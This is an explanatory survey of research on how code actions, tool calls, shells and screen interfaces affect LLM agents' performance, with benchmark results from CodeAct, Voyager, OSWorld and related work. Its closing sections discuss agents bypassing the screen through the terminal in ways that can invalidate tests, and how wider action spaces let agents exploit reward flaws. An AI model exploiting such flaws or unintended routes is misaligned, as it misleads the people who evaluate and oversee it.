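Suppose an agent has to find the three largest of 40 towns. One tool returns a town's population, and another returns its former name. The population records list five of the towns only under their former names. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests 40 populations, finds five missing, requests those five towns' former names and then requests their populations under those names. That takes 50 calls, in at least three rounds even if the model sends independent calls together. The model then has to rank the towns itself.

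An agent that can write code can do all of this with one short program:

```python
sizes = {}
for town in towns:
    n = population(town)
    if n is None:
        n = population(former_name(town))
    sizes[town] = n
print(sorted(sizes, key=sizes.get, reverse=True)[:3])
```

The loop looks up every town, the condition handles missing entries, and `sizes` stores the results until the last line sorts them. The model receives only three names instead of 50 results. The program would be just as short for 4,000 towns. A program that an agent writes and runs this way is a *code action*.

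The agent makes the same 50 lookups either way, so in this example code adds composition but no reach. In practice, an interpreter usually adds some reach too, because the agent can calculate exactly, import existing software and perhaps open files. Code actions also require a little more foresight, because the agent writes the program before it sees any results. If some towns are missing and the program doesn't handle that, the agent will need a second program to fill the gaps.

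### CodeAct

Researchers had already let language models control robots and game characters by writing code. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general design called CodeAct. At each turn, the model writes Python, an interpreter runs it, and the model receives the output or an error message. The model can then correct the program or continue from the stored results. Python suits this because models have seen much code in training and can use the many existing software packages.

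The researchers tested 17 models with code and with two older formats: JSON, a standard notation for structured data, and text in a fixed pattern. On tasks that needed only one call, where loops and conditions couldn't help, most models did about as well or better with code than with the other formats. On 82 harder tasks, typically needing several calls to several tools, 12 of the 17 models had their best success rate with code. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent of these tasks with code, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON. It also needed two fewer turns on average with code.

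Weak models gained little from writing code. No open-weight model solved more than 16 percent of the tasks in any format, and one commercial model, Claude Instant, did better with JSON. The test also allowed only ten turns per task, which favoured code because an agent that makes one call per turn cannot finish a task that needs 15 calls.

### Programs against structured calls in newer models

Code actions have since become a commercial feature. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how its Claude models can write a program that calls tools and filters the results before they reach the context window.

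In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared code and structured JSON calls in 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They wanted tasks where the format might matter more than in Yang and colleagues' coding tests, where pass rates differed little. The table gives the average accuracy over all 14 models, calculated from the published results for each model.

| Test | Tasks | Structured calls | Code | Models that did at least as well with code |
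|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 11 |
| Chains of 2 to 20 calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 7 |
| 7 to 48 independent calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 13 |
| Only relevant tools listed | 31 | 83.6% | 72.6% | 4 |
| 128 tools listed | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 6 |

On the mixed tasks, most models did better with code, but three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower. In longer programs, they wrote a backslash and the letter n instead of starting a new line, so the programs failed to run. The other models scored 82.3 percent with code and 78.0 percent without it. Two of the newest, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra, each gained 10.6 points.

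Patel and colleagues report that code had no advantage on short chains but scored 18.8 points higher on chains of 12 or more calls. That lead comes from few tasks, since only ten of the 52 chains had 13 or more calls. Across chains of all lengths, half the models did worse with code. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1 to 40.4 percent because of the newline error. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5 to 73.1 percent, although the paper states that every Anthropic model held up on all the tests.

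These chains also don't test whether an agent can react to real results, because the tools were stand-ins that just returned their inputs and so could never return anything unexpected. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. Since the circle tool did not return a circumference, the model's program calculated 2π × 7 itself and passed the answer on. The score depended on making the right calls with the right inputs.

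The tests with many independent calls have a simpler explanation. A model that makes structured calls has to write out each one, while a program can use a loop. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required structured call when there were 70 or fewer, but it began omitting some at 72 and failed completely at 100. With code, it made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 as structured calls, so not every model has this limit.

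Listing 128 tools instead of a short list did little harm to accuracy, which on average fell by 2.3 points with structured calls and rose by 5.5 points with code. The rise came mostly from models that had done badly with the short list. The added tools came from unrelated fields, which probably made them easy to ignore.

### Programs that use real results

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested programs that work with real returned values in *HyperTool*. They trained two Qwen3 models to write blocks of code that call several tools, pass values between them and return one result. For comparison, they trained the same models to make one call at a time, using the same tasks, teacher model and filtering method. On a benchmark of tasks with working software services, the smaller model solved 33.3 percent with code and 20.9 percent with single calls. The larger model solved 35.3 percent with code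 and 24.2 percent with single calls.

The gain depended on the kind of task. In financial analysis, the smaller model's success rate rose from 32.5 to 62.5 percent, and it used 78 percent fewer tokens. In web search, its success rate rose only from 16 to 18 percent, and it used more tokens. Du and colleagues suggest keeping a result inside the program if it only feeds the next step, and returning it to the model if it might change the plan or needs judgement. Web searches often produce results that should be returned to the model.

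The researchers stopped any attempt that exceeded 50 tool calls or 128,000 tokens. Agents with code fitted more operations into fewer turns, which may explain some of their advantage.

When the smaller model could choose between code blocks and single calls, its success rate was 26.9 percent, lower than with code blocks alone. A code block can contain a single call, and 44.3 percent of them did, so the additional option didn't let the model do anything new and only added a choice it could get wrong.

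### Why a tool makes more solutions reachable

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a mathematical account of what a model gains from a tool such as a Python interpreter. They treat a model as a probability distribution, which gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability p(y | x), and they use three definitions:

- The *support* is the set of all responses with a probability above zero.
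- The *empirical support* is the set of responses with a probability of at least ε, a small threshold such as one in a million.
- The *feasible support* under a budget of B tokens is the set of methods that the model can carry out in at least one response of B tokens or fewer. The budget covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool.

Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can make a model's rare responses common but can't create responses outside the model's original support, meaning those it had no chance of giving. Lin and Xu set out to show that a tool can get round this limit.

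The proof uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary device that answers each new question with a random string of m bits and always gives the same answer to the same question.

1. Take a problem whose solution y* includes the oracle's answer.
2. A model that can call the oracle obtains the answer with certainty. A text-only model has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2^−m.
3. If the two models are otherwise identical, their chances of writing the full solution differ only by this factor:

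q_text(y* | x) = p_tool(y* | x) · 2^−m

4. If m is large enough, a threshold ε lies between the two probabilities. The solution is then in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model.

For example, suppose the model with the tool writes the solution 30 percent of the time and the answer has 40 bits. The text-only model succeeds about three times in 10 trillion attempts. If a solution counts as reachable when a model succeeds at least once in a million attempts, only the model with the tool can reach this one.

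The proof depends on the threshold because a lucky guess is extremely unlikely but not impossible, so the solution remains in the text-only model's ordinary support. The proof therefore doesn't establish Lin and Xu's stronger claim that a tool enlarges the ordinary support.

They also argue that a model with a tool loses nothing, because it can still write any text-only solution by not using the tool. But being able to write such a solution doesn't mean the model will. If having the tool leads the model away from a good text-only solution, that solution may drop below the threshold.

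The oracle argument is about what information a model can reach, and it doesn't depend on composition. A single tool with a single button would be enough if it returned information that the model could not work out. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to web search.

### The cost of working without code

Real computations follow rules, so a text-only model could in principle work through them step by step in text. Lin and Xu also argue that this takes too many tokens. A program can check ten million numbers with a few dozen tokens, because its loop is the same length however often it runs, while a model that writes out each check needs at least ten million tokens. Lin and Xu's experiments had a limit of 16,384 tokens, which is enough for about 800 checks at 20 tokens each.

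The same applies to searching a large network or solving a large set of equations. If the work grows with the size of the problem but the program stays short, then beyond some size only the program fits the budget. At that point, a model with an interpreter can carry out methods that a text-only model cannot. This argument depends on the model being able to compose many operations in one call, since a tool that checked one number per call would save very little.

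The comparison assumes that providing the data uses little of the budget. Lin and Xu give the example of a system with 1,000 equations and 1,000 unknowns, which a single command can solve. But putting its million coefficients in the prompt would exceed the budget before either model begins. The program has an advantage only if it can read the numbers from a file or generate them from a formula.

The theorems show that more solutions become reachable, but not that an agent will find them or plan in order to find them. The oracle proof assumes a model that already makes the right call with reasonable probability, and the token argument concerns only whether a short enough response exists. Experiments are needed to learn how a model comes to choose the right program.

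### What Lin and Xu found in practice

Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3-8B to work with a Python interpreter. They then tested it and a text-only model on 512 hard competition problems, measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With one attempt, the model with the interpreter scored 51.3 percent and the text-only model 35.9 percent. With 256 attempts, they scored 82.0 and 68.4 percent.

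Within those 256 attempts, the tool-using model solved about 79 problems (15.4 percent of all the problems) that the text-only model never solved, while the text-only model solved about nine (1.8 percent) that the tool-using model never did.

To test whether an interpreter helps only with problems that call for heavy calculation, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suited a standard algorithm. The tool user's advantage was largest on the most suitable problems, but it still led by about nine percentage points on the least suitable ones.

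Lin and Xu describe three recurring ways in which the model used code. Sometimes it first reduced the problem by reasoning to one that a program could solve. Asked for which numbers of sides a certain polygon can fit inside a circle, it derived an equation and wrote a program that tested all 10,000 combinations. At other times it used code to explore. In a problem about complex numbers, it guessed √3 from a simple case, tried other cases numerically and then turned to an algebraic argument. It also used code to avoid mistakes in long calculations. The researchers identified these patterns by reading responses and did not count how often each occurred.

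The main comparison has a serious weakness because one model had extra training and a tool, while the other, the original Qwen3-8B, had neither. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model with the same method, but they didn't use it to count newly solvable problems. Some of the 15.4 percent may therefore come from the training rather than the tool.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of training by giving a model the same search tool before and after training. The test used 100 questions that required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, including five that the original had failed, but it failed one that the original had solved. On mathematics problems without the tool, the trained model gained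 three and lost three, so the gain on the search questions may be partly chance. Still, the result suggests that training can make some problems solvable without any change in the available actions.

### Having a tool and using it

A model may rarely use a tool it is given, and its accuracy can still fall. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, gave Python to two Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason at length in text. The smaller model called it 0.07 times per problem on average, and the larger one almost never did. On hard mathematics problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 54.3 to 50.3 percent, and the larger model's fell from 66.0 to 58.0 percent. Both models could still reason as before, but the offer of a tool seems to have disturbed their reasoning.

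Training got the models to use Python, but it could also make them less accurate without it. After Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model only on examples with code, its text-only accuracy fell from 54.3 to 34.1 percent. With no interpreter available, it wrote programs anyway and made up their output until it ran out of tokens. Adding text-only examples to the training raised its text-only accuracy to 49.0 percent. Lin and Xu argue that a tool user can always fall back on text, which is truer of an ideal model than of this one.

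Lin and Xu showed how much a change in training can affect tool use. Their model tended to reason in text for a long time and turn to Python near the end, so they tried rewarding it for using code earlier. Their training method compares several answers to the same problem, and when all of them are correct, the reward for correctness cancels out and only the difference in timing remains. The method therefore penalised about half of the correct answers just for using code later than average, and training became unstable.

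A revised version added the bonus for early code after this comparison and capped it so that a correct answer always received a positive signal. On a set of competition problems, the model's first code call came about 1,000 tokens into the response on average, down from about 4,000. The number of times the model ran code rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem. On one hard problem, the median number of runs rose from 2 to 13.

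The model used Python earlier and more often, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Access to Python therefore did not determine when or how often the model used it.

Models with the same interpreter also differ in how they reason with it. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. Both stronger and weaker models divided problems into smaller parts. Two of three models improved when trained on examples with more of these behaviours. Working backwards from a goal can be part of planning, but the interpreter alone did not produce it.

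### Voyager and programs that become new actions

Code also lets an agent add to its own set of actions. An early example is Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that uses GPT-4 to play *Minecraft*. Voyager writes JavaScript programs from ready-made commands, such as mining a block or crafting an item. When a program works, Voyager stores it in a library with a description. Later programs can call it as a single step, so the agent gradually builds its own compound actions.

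GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current situation. Voyager then finds the five most relevant programs in its library, writes a new one and runs it. The game and the interpreter report any problems, and a second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It was also the only one to make a diamond tool, though it did so in just one of three runs. The researchers then placed it in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows how many rounds it needed on average in successful runs, with and without its library:

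| Task | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one of three runs failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager's library of stored programs also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which solved three of the four tasks at least once with the library and none without it.

But the library was only one source of Voyager's success. Without it, the agent's discovery of new items eventually levelled off. Replacing the proposed tasks with random ones cut the number of items found by 93 percent, and removing the check on whether a task was complete cut it by 73 percent. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did. The growing set of actions was useful mainly because the agent also had suitable goals, a way to recognise success and a capable model. None of these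 tests replaced code with single commands, so they don't show how much Voyager gained from code itself.

Later projects have changed who writes the programs and how new ones enter the library. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes Odyssey, a *Minecraft* agent that starts with 40 basic and 183 compound skills. Without them, a small model mostly fails to write programs that run. In ASPIRE, a system for robots, several coding agents share a library, and a repair enters the library only after a separate agent has reproduced its success.

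Many current agents use a format called Agent Skills, in which a skill is a folder of instructions that may also contain programs. People still write most of these skills by hand, according to *EvoSkill* (2026). *SkillsBench* (2026) found that skills from human experts helped all 18 combinations of model and harness it tested, but that skills the agents wrote for themselves could not replace them. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and some skills contained errors stated as fact.

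Repeated testing can make up for flaws in the skills an agent writes. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent passed 45.5 percent of the benchmark's tests without skills, 42.9 percent with skills it had written itself and 56.4 percent with human-written ones. With skills that a program had repeatedly tested and revised, it passed 60.7 percent. Like Voyager's results, this suggests that an agent benefits from writing its own actions if there is a reliable way to tell which ones work.

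### Tools in the model's own vocabulary

*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes EARL, a method that adds tool actions to the vocabulary from which a model chooses its next output, instead of having the model call tools through text. For example, the model can choose an action that opens a calculator. It can then choose only calculator keys until it presses "=", which returns the result and restores the ordinary vocabulary.

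A model has no experience with new actions and might never try them. EARL therefore gives each new action about the same initial probability as the word that describes it, such as "calculate". During training, it also inserts the new action into some of the model's attempts, at a point where that word would have been likely. If all the original attempts at a problem fail, the model learns from the difference between the altered attempts and the originals.

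Yue and colleagues tested EARL on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They compared it with a model that was trained in the same way but called the calculator through text. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 75.2 percent of the puzzles with EARL and 38.3 percent with text calls. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 84.3 and 55.2 percent. The gap was smaller in a separate Countdown experiment, at 80.1 against 67.2 percent.

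Both versions had the same calculator, so EARL didn't let the model do anything new. It enlarged the overall action space but gave the model fewer choices while it was using the tool. Having fewer choices may have prevented mistakes. The smaller text-based model entered a number that wasn't in the puzzle 0.74 times per attempt on average, and EARL almost never did.

EARL also wrote more phrases that the researchers associate with planning, about 20 per attempt compared with three. The project page, *EARL*, lists these phrases, which include "far from" and "different approach". They suggest that the model was responding to its results, but they are weak evidence of planning because a model can write "different approach" without predicting where that approach will lead. The researchers also did not test whether the phrases influenced the model's next choice.

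EARL learned to sort hidden numbers using only two operations, one to compare two items and one to swap them. It was not given a sorting procedure, and the reward penalised excessive use of either operation. After about 70 training steps, it sorted four items perfectly, with an average of 1.9 swaps, the smallest possible number. It averaged 5.7 comparisons, more than the 4.9 of insertion sort, a standard textbook method. When the researchers removed a few redundant comparisons from its procedure, the average fell to 4.8, close to the optimum of 4.7. The model still made mistakes with five items.

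## How computer-use agents choose between screen, interface calls and shell

Most software has no tools written for language models, but nearly all of it has an on-screen interface. A *computer-use agent* operates software through that interface, much as a person does. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking or typing. The harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model ends the task.

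*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists only 11 kinds of screen action for OSWorld, a widely used test of computer-use agents: pressing keys, typing text, moving the mouse, four kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, waiting and ending the task. But a click needs a position, and a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels has 2,073,600 of them. A drag needs two positions, which gives about 4.3 trillion combinations.

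Many of these options are duplicates. A button 100 pixels wide and 30 high covers 3,000 positions, and clicking any of them does the same thing. Recognising the right button is a bigger difficulty for the agent than the number of pixels.

An agent that can click and type can do almost anything a user could do at the same computer, including opening a terminal window and entering commands. Removing its shell tool therefore doesn't necessarily keep it from using a shell.

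An agent can also bypass the screen. Many programs and websites have an *application programming interface*, or API, a set of operations that other programs can use. An agent can call these operations, or it can run a script that changes files.

### One spreadsheet task by three routes

The research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld's tasks, one of which begins with a spreadsheet open on the screen. The agent has to fill every blank cell between B1 and E30 with the value in the cell above. Suppose 40 of the 120 cells in this range are blank.

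An agent that uses only the screen can click on each blank cell and type the value shown above it, which takes about 80 actions. It may misread a number, click one row too low or overlook a blank cell outside the window. If each action succeeds 99 percent of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it gets all 80 right only 45 percent of the time. In practice, it can often see a mistake in the next screenshot and undo it.

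The second route uses interface calls, which is possible only if someone has built the tools. *UltraCUA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called `set_cell_values`, which takes the name of a sheet and a list of cells with their new values. The agent needs one call to read the sheet, if it has a tool for that, and another to write all 40 values. It still has to work out the values itself, and naming the wrong sheet would misplace all of them.

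The third route is a short script:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("table.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in range(2, 31):
    for col in range(2, 6):
        if sheet.cell(row, col).value is None:
            sheet.cell(row, col).value = sheet.cell(row - 1, col).value
book.save("table.xlsx")
```

The loop works from top to bottom, so consecutive blank cells all receive the value above them. It begins at row 2 because there is nothing above row 1. The agent has to find the right file, but it doesn't have to read or copy any values.

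The script is the shortest route but not always the safest, because its side effects are harder to see. It changes the file on disk while the open window still shows the old version. The script misses any unsaved edits, and if the user later saves from the window, the old values may overwrite the new ones. The spreadsheet program's undo command can't undo the script's changes.

### Browsing and APIs on the web

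In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o with three sets of actions on WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of several kinds of website. One agent could only browse, reading each page as an *accessibility tree*, a structured list of buttons, links and fields of the kind screen readers use. Another could only write Python code that called the websites' APIs, and a third could do both.

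| Website | API operations | Browsing only | API only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Reddit copy (forum) | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks across several sites | – | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | – | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

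The number of API operations did not predict success well. The agent did about as well with the map's 53 operations as with GitLab's 988, because both sets covered most of what the tasks required. The Reddit copy originally had 18 operations and no way to vote on posts. When the researchers added 13 more, the API-only agent's success rate rose from 9.4 to 18.9 percent.

Browsing helped mainly where the API had gaps. It added about half a percentage point on GitLab and the map, but 21 points on shop administration and 33 on the Reddit copy. In one task, the agent had to delete a product's negative reviews. The API had no operation for this, and browsing alone took too many steps. The agent that could use both found the product's page through the API and deleted the reviews in the browser.

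This agent used both browsing and the API in 77.7 percent of tasks, only browsing in 14.3 percent and only the API in 8 percent. It didn't always choose well. When it had to find the email address of a project's most active contributor, it only browsed and ran out of steps, while the API-only agent needed one call.

The agents with API access could also write loops and conditions, so the comparison isn't purely between pages and APIs. In another task, the agent had to count one person's contributions to a project. The browsing agent scrolled through a long list until it reached its 15-step limit. The API agent retrieved the list and counted the matching entries in three lines of code.

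*AgentOccam* (2024) improved a web agent without adding interface calls or a shell. It simplified the agent's actions and the descriptions of web pages it received, so that a model trained mostly on text could understand them more easily. On WebArena, the agent scored 9.8 and 5.9 points higher than two agents with more complicated designs. Because both the actions and the page descriptions changed, the result doesn't show how much the simpler actions helped. It does suggest that browsing agents of the time did poorly partly because of how web pages were presented to them.

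APIs are unlikely to replace browsing entirely. They usually allow far fewer actions than the pages people use, so an agent often has to return to the page (*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, 2025).

### Code and screen on the desktop

OSWorld allows a similar comparison for desktop software. Its tasks involve programs such as spreadsheets, browsers and image editors, and the results are checked automatically. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of three models for such tasks. An orchestrator divides up the task and assigns each part either to a programmer, which writes scripts, or to an operator, which uses the screen. The researchers also tested the programmer and the operator alone.

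| Tasks | Code only | Screen only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Browser, email and media player | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| Image and code editors | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Several programs | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All tasks | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |
| Average steps | 1.14 | 11.20 | 10.15 |

Having both routes helped most with office documents, where agents often have to edit data and operate the program on screen. On the 24 operating-system tasks, the full system solved one fewer than the screen-only operator.

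The average of 1.14 steps for code covers only tasks the programmer solved, which were probably the ones best suited to code. The full system needed almost as many steps as the operator alone because many tasks still required the screen. Longer attempts failed more often, but this may be partly because harder tasks take more steps.

The orchestrator's ability also mattered. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's o3 with the smaller o4-mini in this role, the success rate fell from 60.8 to 43.4 percent, although the programmer, the operator and the available actions stayed the same. The orchestrator also plans the work, so the choice of route does not explain the whole drop.

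### When an extra route makes an agent worse

In many agents, one model has to both choose the route and carry out the task. Jia and colleagues added 158 tools to OSWorld's screen actions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software, and found that the tools helped most models. But in *ToolCUA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the same tools made most models worse. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) added a shell instead, and performance fell sharply in models they had not trained to use it.

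The table shows some of these results. Each attempt had a limit of 50 steps.

| Comparison by | Model | Added route | Success: screen only | Success: with added route | Steps: screen only | Steps: with added route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | o3 | Tools | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tools | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | Tools | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
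| Hu and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | Tools | 47.7% | 43.5% | 23.6 | 19.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Tools | 61.9% | 48.4% | 23.3 | 19.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | ToolCUA-8B, trained with tools | Tools | 42.9% | 46.8% | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | Shell | 38.8% | 18.4% | 31.6 | 22.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, trained | Shell | 50.4% | 53.6% | 22.1 | 14.0 |

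The two results for Claude 4 Sonnet point in opposite directions because its screen-only scores differ, while its scores with tools are almost identical. Jia and colleagues used one agent design for all models and note that this may have shifted some models' results. Hu and colleagues left out tasks that cannot be completed. Differences in the screen-only tests may explain the disagreement, though neither team checked this.

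The older models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were poor at using the screen, so the tools helped by letting them avoid it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was already much better at using the screen and may have lost accuracy by switching to the tools.

Agents that took fewer steps weren't always more efficient. With a shell, the untrained Qwen model stopped sooner but solved less than half as many tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter attempts to early failure.

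Giving an agent another way to act can also hurt its performance even if the agent rarely uses it. EvoCUA-32B, a model specialised in computer use, became less accurate when given a shell, though it used the shell for only 0.15 percent of its steps. Merely offering Python had a similar effect on the two Qwen3 models that Cheng and colleagues tested on mathematics.

Jia and colleagues report a "tool invocation rate" of at most 36.3 percent. This is the share of tasks that an agent solved while using tools where they helped and avoiding them where they did not. It doesn't measure how often agents used tools, so an agent that used them constantly but failed every task would score zero.

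The agents normally saw only the tools relevant to the current program. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw all 158 tools, its success rate under a 15-step limit fell from 20.5 to 15.5 percent.

### Learning when to switch

Chen and colleagues ran the cleanest test of adding a shell. They trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B with the screen alone and another with both the screen and a shell, using similar amounts of example data and the same reinforcement-learning tasks. The version with a shell solved 3.2 percentage points more of the tasks and needed about a third fewer steps.

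To teach the second version when to use the shell, the researchers first ran each training task 16 times with the screen, 16 with the shell and 16 with both, then labelled the tasks where the shell had a clear advantage. During training, the agent received a small bonus if it solved a task and its use of the shell matched the label. It also received a penalty for each command that failed to run.

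Removing the bonus changed accuracy little, but reinforcement learning then shortened attempts by 18 percent instead of 29 percent. The fully trained agent used the shell for 64 percent of its steps. One untrained agent used it about as often but did worse than it did with the screen alone, so frequent shell use alone doesn't explain the trained agent's gain.

Training can also make an agent more selective. Yang, Yang and colleagues first trained their UltraCUA-7B model on examples that mixed screen actions and tools. It solved 25.1 percent of OSWorld tasks with its tools switched off and 27.0 percent with them on. In a larger system that used o3 as its planner, switching tools on raised the share of tasks solved from 44.0 to 48.2 percent.

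They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, adding a bonus for using tools on tasks it solved. Despite the bonus, the agent used tools less often, apparently because it had learned to avoid calls that did more harm than good. Failed tasks with tool calls fell from 122 to 66, while successful tasks with tool calls rose by 5 percent. The agent's overall success rate rose to 28.9 percent.

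### How newer models divide the work

In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models three ways to use a computer: code and shell commands, the accessibility tree, and the screen. An agent can use the tree to press a named button or fill in a named field without locating it in a screenshot. Some programs omit parts of their display from the tree, so the agent may still need a screenshot.

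The researchers' main test was OSWorld 2.0. According to Epoch AI, its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents take more than 250 steps per attempt on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. With all three routes, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.2 percent of the tasks at a cost of $22.67 per task. The official result for the same model with an ordinary computer-use loop was 31.4 percent at $28.43. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 32.4 percent but had the highest average score with partial credit, 72.4 percent.

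On the original OSWorld, models with the same three routes used them very differently. The table shows how they divided their desktop calls, which exclude code and shell commands:

| Model | Accessibility tree | Screen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 20% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 68% | 32% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 49% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 94% | 71.6% |

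The two most successful models had nearly opposite habits. Claude mostly used the screen but often put several actions into one call. The available actions therefore didn't determine the strategy, and more than one strategy worked well. All four models did better than they had with CUA Driver, another interface that offers the same three routes.

The models other than Claude often used one route to observe and another to act. In about 30 percent of the tasks where they used the screen, they used it only for screenshots and carried out their desktop actions through the tree.

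Switching routes can also make the agent click the wrong thing. Suppose it takes a screenshot, presses a button through the tree and then clicks a position it chose from the screenshot. If the button has opened a window over that position, the click may land on the window instead. To prevent this, the interface checks the window layout before each click. If the layout has changed, it blocks the click and sends a new screenshot.

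The agents also received written instructions on how to use and combine the routes. Removing these instructions raised GPT-5.4's rate of formatting errors from 1.4 to 17.4 percent of its desktop calls but lowered its success rate by only 1.6 percentage points, so the instructions mainly reduced repeated attempts.

### Shortcuts through the terminal

Scores on the original OSWorld have risen quickly. When the test came out in 2024, the best model solved 12.24 percent of the tasks and people solved 72.36 percent, according to the project page, *OSWorld*. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0 percent without a separate coding tool or accessibility tree, and the best system of any kind had reached 90.2 percent. The two 2026 scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results.

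The comparison with people is approximate. The human testers were college students, some of whom probably didn't know the programs, and OSWorld's developers revised most of the instructions in 2025. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10 percent of the revised tasks.

High scores don't necessarily show that an agent is good at using a screen. Epoch AI's reviewers judged that about 15 percent of the tasks need only a terminal. In another 30 percent, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts, as in the spreadsheet example.

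Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results support this concern. GPT-5.4's success rate was 66.1 percent without its screen tools and 65.6 percent with them, so it could apparently do these tasks about as well without seeing the screen. It could still operate buttons and fields in graphical programs through the accessibility tree.

Agents can use the terminal even when they aren't given a tool for running code. Epoch AI describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to collect contact details from several documents and put them in a spreadsheet. Its harness provided no such tool, but the model installed two Python packages for working with data. To do this, it needed access to the terminal and had to know that the packages existed and how to use them. Epoch AI found other cases but didn't measure how common they were.

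Such shortcuts may not be exploits. Some OSWorld tasks explicitly call for the terminal, such as one where the user asks for help closing a frozen program from the command line. Others, such as installing an extension from a file, don't specify a method. The automatic check tests only the final state, so it doesn't penalise an unexpected route.

A script is a good solution for someone who just wants the blank cells filled, provided it causes no unwanted side effects. A check of the final state can miss side effects. For example, if the check examines only the saved file, the agent passes even if the user's open window still shows the old values.

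The same script invalidates the test if the score is meant to predict how well an agent can use the screen. A company may need an agent to operate a program only through a remote display, with no access to its files or an API. An agent that earned its score by editing files could fail there.

Testers could measure screen use on its own by blocking the terminal and the accessibility tree, or by reporting separately which tasks an agent solved through the screen. They could also choose tasks that are harder to solve with scripts, such as the browser, email and media-player tasks on which CoAct-1's programmer did far worse than its screen operator.

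## How wider action spaces open the way to exploits

An agent that fills in a spreadsheet with a script may have found a good solution or spoiled a test of screen use, depending on what the test's designers wanted to measure. An agent can score well in a way the designers did not intend only if the score or the environment has a flaw, the agent's actions can reach that flaw, the agent is skilled enough to find it, and its training or instructions favour using it.

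A wider action space mainly gives an agent the actions an exploit requires. For example, the grid robot that collects points by stepping off its charging point and back on must be able to move back. If it can only stay put or move east, it reaches the charging point at most once, and the flaw in the reward does no harm. Even if it can also move west, it still has to discover the trick, and its training has to reward the total number of points. The seekers in hide-and-seek could take every action needed for box surfing from their first game, but discovered it only late in training.

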